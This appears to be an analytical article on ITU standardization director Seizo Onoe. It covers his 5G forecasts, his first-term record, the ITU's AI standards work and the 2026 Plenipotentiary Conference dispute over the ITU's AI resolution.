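He was also right that 5G would not quickly replace 4G. In the third quarter of 2026 there were still about 4.4 billion 4G subscriptions, compared with 3.4 billion for 5G. Nearly 100 of the roughly 390 operators that sell 5G have a standalone network, which works without relying on a 4G network. Some of those operators are very large, however, and Ericsson estimates that there are 2.12 billion standalone subscriptions.

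His point about spectrum has held up less well. DOCOMO had launched LTE on frequencies it already used, and 5G can also run on frequencies an operator already uses. But much of 5G's gain in speed and capacity comes from wide channels in the mid-band, between the traditional mobile frequencies and millimetre waves, and many operators had to acquire that spectrum.

### Does a new generation cost more?

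Onoe supported his claim about investment with a chart of DOCOMO's capital spending over 18 years. He asked audiences to guess from it when the company had launched 3G and LTE. The launches were hard to spot because spending rose only somewhat before 3G and did not rise before LTE, while the network's capacity grew several hundred or a thousand times. He concluded that cheaper capacity justifies a new generation even if nobody knows what new services it will bring.

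If traffic grew a thousandfold over those 18 years, it grew by about 47 percent a year. With flat spending, investment per unit of data would have fallen by about a third every year. This is a strong argument that new equipment carries data more cheaply.

DOCOMO's flat spending does not show that a new generation costs an operator nothing extra. Companies tend to base their budgets on what they earn, so the flat line may show only what DOCOMO could afford. Spending might also have fallen without a new network to build. And DOCOMO is one company in a rich, densely populated country. Onoe was answering Kim Kyllesbech Larsen's analysis, which found that few operators could expect a return on 5G because they would need so many small cells. He replied that operators would combine high and low frequencies, reuse 4G equipment and extend the range with large antenna arrays. These are good reasons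 to expect lower costs, but they have no bearing on revenue.

### Two laws of generations

Onoe also offered two "laws", partly as a joke. The first was that the old generation booms just before the next one arrives. EDGE, an upgrade of GSM, flourished before W-CDMA, and HSPA+ did so before LTE. For 5G, he thought operators might sell improved 4G under the new name. AT&T did this in early 2019, when phones on its upgraded 4G network began to display "5G E".

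The second law, which he first presented in April 2017, is that only even-numbered generations are great successes. He explained it in a Japanese essay, *移動通信のデータ速度はどこまで上がるか？（パート 4）* (2019). The analogue systems of 1G differed from region to region and reached few people. GSM, the main 2G system, became the first global standard in practice, and demand exceeded expectations. 3G spread slowly, but 4G spread very fast, and demand again exceeded expectations.

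The rule rests on only four cases. If each generation had an even chance of great success, chance alone would produce an alternating pattern one time in eight, because two of the 16 possible sequences alternate perfectly. Onoe also found the rule after seeing the results, when some other neat pattern might have served as well.

Nor did he fix a definition of success. GSM qualifies as a global standard although it never reached Japan, where W-CDMA began.

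The law was hard to refute. Onoe said that 5G would still be a normal success, and that collaboration with other industries could make it a great one. The law would therefore hold if 5G disappointed, and collaboration would explain the exception if it did well. He also said that 6G might turn out to be the complete form of 5G, or that 5G might be the last generation and keep evolving.

He soon softened the forecast. In the 2018 paper he said he had only wanted the industry to be more realistic, and urged everyone to join the move to 5G. In the 2019 essay he thought 5G might break the second law, and the first no longer seemed to him to apply because 5G was arriving too early for 4G to make a comeback. In January 2020 he wrote in *移動通信のデータ速度はどこまで上がるか？（パート 5）* that his ominous predictions would probably be wrong, which he considered fortunate.

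### How 5G turned out

People have adopted 5G quickly. Operators added around 660 million 5G subscriptions in 2025, according to Ericsson (2026). LTE had an estimated 200 million in total at the end of 2013, four years after its launch, according to the European Patent Office. The comparison favors 5G because far more people already had smartphones when it launched, but Baburajan reports that 5G should overtake 4G in 2027, eight years after launch. 5G is also a single global standard, and Ericsson describes the latest annual growth in mobile traffic, 22 percent, as higher than expected. By the standards Onoe applied to 2G and 4G, 5G is a great success and his second law has failed.

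The early promises for 5G also included driverless cars and remote medicine. Video still makes up about 77 percent of mobile traffic. That doesn't prove the newer services have failed to arrive, because a remote-control signal needs little data, but most operators also still lack the standalone networks that the more ambitious services depend on. Onoe's suggestion that the industry would have to wait for 6G to see all its hopes for 5G fulfilled has therefore held up better than the law from which he derived it.

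Adoption figures are not enough to test his economic claim. That would require comparing operators' revenue and investment before and after 5G across many countries. The full cost of 5G is also not yet known, because operators outside mainland China have so far upgraded only about 40 percent of their sites to mid-band 5G.

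## What has he done as director, and where does AI come in?

When Onoe ran for a second term, Japan published a list of what he had achieved in his first. It appears in the candidacy papers that Bogdan-Martin circulated and, with small differences, on the campaign website of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The main items match his four promises of 2022 roughly as follows:

| Promise in 2022 | Achievement claimed in 2025 |
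|---|---|
| An open and inclusive programme | Record attendance at the 2024 assembly in New Delhi |
| A new ecosystem | Joint work with other standards bodies; meetings with company executives |
| Outreach worldwide | A new programme to help developing countries with standards |
| Efficient and effective management | A reorganized bureau, with a new Strategic Engagement Department |

The list also credits him with AI for Good, the ITU's programme of summits and projects on beneficial uses of AI, although his 2022 platform had no separate heading for AI.

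### The New Delhi assembly

The World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly, which sets up the study groups and gives them their instructions, met once in Onoe's first term, in New Delhi in October 2024. His candidacy papers claim it drew a record number of countries and attendees but give neither figure. In a lecture that the ITU Association of Japan published in February 2026, he said several people had told him it was the most successful assembly ever held.

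According to the lecture, the members considered very many proposals, agreed on eight new resolutions and revised 44 old ones. They also merged the study groups for cable television and multimedia into Study Group 21, which reduced the number of groups from eleven to the ten listed in a presentation by the ITU (2025).

One of the new resolutions, number 101, deals with AI. Onoe said in the lecture that this and other resolutions made clear that the whole sector should be involved in such new fields. This gave his bureau a mandate from its own members to work on AI. The members made the decisions, however, and a director can claim only that the meeting ran well enough for them to agree on so much.

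### Industry, developing countries and management

Onoe had run as the candidate who knew industry. According to the candidacy papers, more than 30 senior executives took part in his meetings for company leaders, and he started a workshop on industry engagement and a series of webinars for technology chiefs. The papers don't give the number of meetings or show whether the companies then sent more engineers to the study groups. A count of new member companies, like the one Jamoussi gave in 2022, would have been more informative than the number of executives.

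His first priority in 2022 was to get new standards into use sooner in poorer countries. The bureau now has a new version of its programme for this, Bridging the Standardization Gap. In 2025, for example, the ITU's standardization and development sectors used Japanese funding to hold workshops on AI technology and standards in India, Malaysia, Bhutan and Cambodia. The workshops trained 253 people from 16 countries, according to the secretary-general's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) to the ITU's governing Council. Telecompaper's *TTA and ITU agree to promote ICT standards for South Korean tech* reports that in July 2026 the ITU and TTA, South Korea's telecommunications standards body, adopted a declaration on wider use of standards in Asia and the Pacific.

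These activities are useful, but they are evidence of training, and the promise was about adoption. To judge it, a reader would need to know how long poorer countries take to put a new standard into use and whether that time has shortened. The candidacy papers contain no such figure. His official ITU biography also lists the broader aim of affordable broadband for everyone, which no standards bureau could achieve by itself.

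The best outside evidence on management covers the ITU as a whole. Eun-ju Kim, who held senior posts there from 2000 to 2025, collected it in a Korean newspaper column, *전쟁과 AI 시대의 국제전기통신연합* (2026). Britain's National Audit Office, the ITU's external auditor, approved the accounts for 2025 but found that staff applied internal rules inconsistently and that responsibilities were often unclear. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit reported that the ITU had carried out only 40.3 percent of the recommendations it had accepted, against an average of 81.2 percent, which placed it last of 28 organisations. Kim also counted 41 judgments on ITU staff cases at the international labour tribunal since 2019, the highest rate per employee among the seven UN agencies she compared.

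It would be unfair to blame Onoe for all of this. The recommendations go back to 2017, he runs only one of the three bureaus, and a judgment can go in the employer's favour. But he is one of the five elected officials who lead the organisation, and nothing in Kim's figures suggests that efficient management has spread beyond his bureau.

### The bureau's share of the AI work

The ITU started AI for Good in 2017, six years before Onoe took office, and more than 50 UN bodies now support it. The general secretariat and all three bureaus take part. A review that Bogdan-Martin ordered in 2025 found more than 100 AI activities across the union, from school clubs in Africa to flood warnings. She also has a more visible political role than Onoe. In July 2026 the ITU launched an AI for Good Global Commission, with Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and the head of the software company Salesforce, Marc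 Benioff, as co-chairs and Bogdan-Martin as vice-chair, according to Telecompaper's *ITU formally launches 'AI for Good Global Commission'*.

Onoe's campaign materials give different attendance figures for the AI for Good summit. The website puts attendance at more than 5,000, and the candidacy papers put it at more than 10,000. The website text probably predates the July 2025 summit. The ITU counted over 11,000 people from 169 countries that month, but this figure includes attendance at a second UN conference held alongside the summit.

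His bureau's clearest contribution is the standards. Much of this work is closely tied to telecommunications. Study Group 12, for example, works on machine-learning models that predict call quality, and Study Group 13 works on AI in future networks. Other groups work on subjects less closely tied to telecommunications. Study Group 5 has a standard for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems, and Study Group 21 works with other bodies on an image format that uses machine learning to compress pictures. Study Group 17 is drafting security standards for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

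The number of ITU standards on AI has grown quickly. In a 2024 speech, transcribed in Digital Watch's *The role of standards in shaping a safe and sustainable AI-driven future*, Onoe counted over 100 published AI standards and around 120 in development. By March 2026 the ITU's total was over 470, but that figure also includes "related publications", so the two are not quite comparable. Neither figure shows how many of the standards anyone uses.

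His bureau also works with ISO, the general international standards organisation, and IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. The three held the first International AI Standards Summit alongside the New Delhi assembly. The second took place in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025, and the organisers expected more than 300 participants from 65 countries, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). (The British trade association techUK (2025) called this one the first.) Its outcome was the Seoul Statement, in which the three bodies committed themselves to four things:

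- considering the social effects of AI as well as the technology when they write standards
- understanding better how standards and human rights affect each other
- bringing a wider range of people into the work
- cooperating with governments and companies on training

The statement came out at 9 a.m. on the first day, so the three secretariats must have agreed on the text beforehand. ISO's published version of the commitments contains no deadlines and names no particular standard. The commitments matter mainly because the three organizations admit in them that AI standards should not be left to engineers alone.

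The joint database lets users search AI standards and technical reports by keyword or industry, including drafts still in preparation. Jamoussi, now Onoe's deputy, presented it at the AI for Good summit on 11 July 2025, and Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025) has the transcript. It opened with more than 700 entries and had over 800 by March 2026. Onoe argued at the launch that no single organisation can cover the whole field, so standards bodies have to complement one another, and a full list helps them coordinate.

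Philippe Metzger, head of the IEC, called the database a stepping stone and said the real test would be what the standards achieved. Britain already had a similar catalogue, and its representative said users found it helpful. A catalogue makes it easier to notice when two bodies are writing the same standard, but one of them must still agree to stop to end the duplication.

### What he thinks AI standards are for

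"Standards are global business deals," Onoe said that morning in his keynote, which appears in Digital Watch's *The role of standards in shaping an AI-driven future* (2025). He meant that a standard records what an industry has agreed to do next, which gives companies the confidence to invest. He said standards had done this for networking and multimedia and must now do it for AI. The view fits his experience in the late 1990s, when he helped rival companies settle on 3G. In an article for World Standards Day that October, *Standards capture consensus on technologies for a better world*, he added that good standards create global markets and reduce costs for everyone.

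Onoe sees standards as a complement to regulation. In 2024 he spoke at AI Governance Day, an AI policy event the ITU held as part of AI for Good. According to ITU's *AI Governance Day*, he said that policy and regulation can establish rules, while standards supply "practical tools to uphold these rules". His example was security controls, which protect safety and privacy. He also described how regulators who want better telephone service work with specialist companies on standards for measuring quality.

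In the telephone example, a regulator cannot enforce a rule about call quality until everyone measures quality in the same way. A technical standard can set the method of measurement, but not how bad a service may be before the company pays a fine. With AI, deciding what is acceptable is often harder than deciding how to measure it, for instance when a government must choose how much error to tolerate in a system that screens welfare claims. Onoe's division of labour leaves those choices to governments.

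By the Seoul summit he was describing standards in loftier terms, as "technical tools to uphold the principles we want to live by". A standard that works as a business deal may not uphold those principles, since companies can agree on something that suits them and harms others. His answer is that an inclusive and transparent process, with consensus required at every step, should produce standards that reflect more than the companies' interests. He has said this in almost the same words in the keynote, in the October article and in his foreword to a report by the ITU (2025), so it is probably best read as the bureau's official line. The answer is reasonable as long as poorer countries and independent experts really do take part, and his work on outreach is unfinished.

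The risks he names are mostly about trust and inequality. In the October article he mentioned deepfakes and misinformation, on which the ITU, ISO, IEC and others had published two papers in July. One maps existing standards and the other advises policymakers. After the 2026 summit, in *AI for Good 2026*, he put AI agents first. He wrote that automated traffic had passed half of all internet traffic, much sooner than anyone expected, and that the world needed ways to establish an agent's identity and whether its behaviour can be trusted. The traffic figure is only a rough guide to the problem because it also includes search-engine crawlers and other simple bots.

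He gave more space in that article to the gap between countries. Only 32 have data centres specialised in AI. Developing countries other than China have half of the world's internet users but less than a tenth of its data-centre capacity, and 90 percent of Africa's data is stored on other continents. He argued that since no country can build everything itself, open standards would let each one choose its suppliers and partners. In these speeches and articles, he does not discuss the loss of human control over AI or the use of AI to build weapons.

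In July 2025, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said on a panel with Onoe that the usual cycle for developing standards was "not fit for purpose for what AI needs". He also warned that the number of standards often confused governments and companies. Onoe replied that the standards bodies had set up new forms of collaboration because AI was moving very fast.

The ITU's response to AI agents illustrates the difficulty. In 2026 it set up a focus group on the identity and trustworthiness of agents, open to lawyers and policy experts as well as engineers. The group is to agree on definitions, design reference architectures and security tests, and plan future standards. It then reports to Study Group 17, whose members would have to draft and approve any Recommendation. This is a careful way to develop standards that many countries will accept, but companies are already selling agents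 to the public, and their methods may become the standard in practice before the ITU has one.

### The dispute in Doha

At the Plenipotentiary Conference of November 2026, the member states faced the question of how far the ITU should go with AI. Their existing instructions were in Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), which told the ITU to study how AI can make networks more efficient and to encourage the kind of networks that AI needs. The resolution also supported AI for Good as a way of working with other UN agencies on AI for development, and told the three bureau directors to keep supporting AI work that helps telecommunications. It gave the ITU no power to regulate AI.

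Six countries or groups of countries proposed changes to the ITU's resolution on artificial intelligence, according to the telecommunications consultant Anthony Rutkowski in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. He considered five of the proposals modest: those from Africa, Europe, the Arab states, Australia, and China, India and Viet Nam together. The sixth came from the United States, which had helped to propose the original resolution in 2022. It now wanted to prohibit ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics, delete references to shared concerns, and replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new term would have fitted the resolution poorly, since much of the ITU's AI work involves tasks such as predicting the quality of a phone call.

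A ban on governance work would also have caused a practical problem, because the UN General Assembly had already created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel on AI, and the ITU helps run the secretariat of both. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, alongside the AI for Good summit.

The case for a wider role rests largely on the needs of poorer countries. Many have few other places where they can take part in writing AI standards on equal terms, and they want help with skills and infrastructure. Kim cites a cooperation proposal from Saudi Arabia and Nigeria as a sign of this demand. Shared standards also work better when more countries adopt them, as Onoe has argued since 2022.

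Kim, however, warned that money and responsibility would be scattered if the ITU repeated what other UN bodies and private groups were doing. She reports that the American delegate opposed a larger ITU role in regulating AI, but she did not side with the American proposal because she thought it would be equally wrong to neglect the AI gap between countries. She wanted the ITU to concentrate on what it does best, which for Onoe's sector means standards that let systems work together. In her view, whether people use those standards matters more than how many there are.

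Australia made a narrower request, that AI for Good be more transparent and financially sustainable and that the Council supervise it more closely. Kim agreed, and wanted ITU projects aimed at publicity to report to the Council on their costs, results and connection to the ITU's core mission. The ITU's March report to the Council supports their case. It describes dozens of AI activities and notes a request for more money, but it doesn't state the cost of any activity and gives much more detail on participants and events than on effects.

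### What the conference decided

The conference ended on 27 November. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists the priorities that delegates agreed, including "promoting the secure and interoperable use of AI technologies". The ITU is also to support international AI standards and good practice that make networks more efficient and resilient, and to help developing countries build the skills to benefit from AI. A separate item covers AI in "smart" cities and villages, which is the field of Study Group 20.

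Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) reported this as an agreement to expand the ITU's AI work. The agreement does expand the amount of work and perhaps its scope, since security and interoperability go somewhat beyond the efficiency that the 2022 resolution stressed. The published priorities do not give the ITU a role in regulating AI. Neither the American ban nor the Council oversight that Australia wanted appears in them, so it is unclear what became of either.

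The final wording of Resolution 214 would answer this. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 158 of the 179 states that attended signed the Final Acts, which contain the conference's decisions. The ITU posted a provisional version on the closing day but restricted it to authorised users. Under the published priorities, Onoe's bureau has to help produce AI standards for security and interoperability and train people in developing countries to use them, which is largely what it was already doing.
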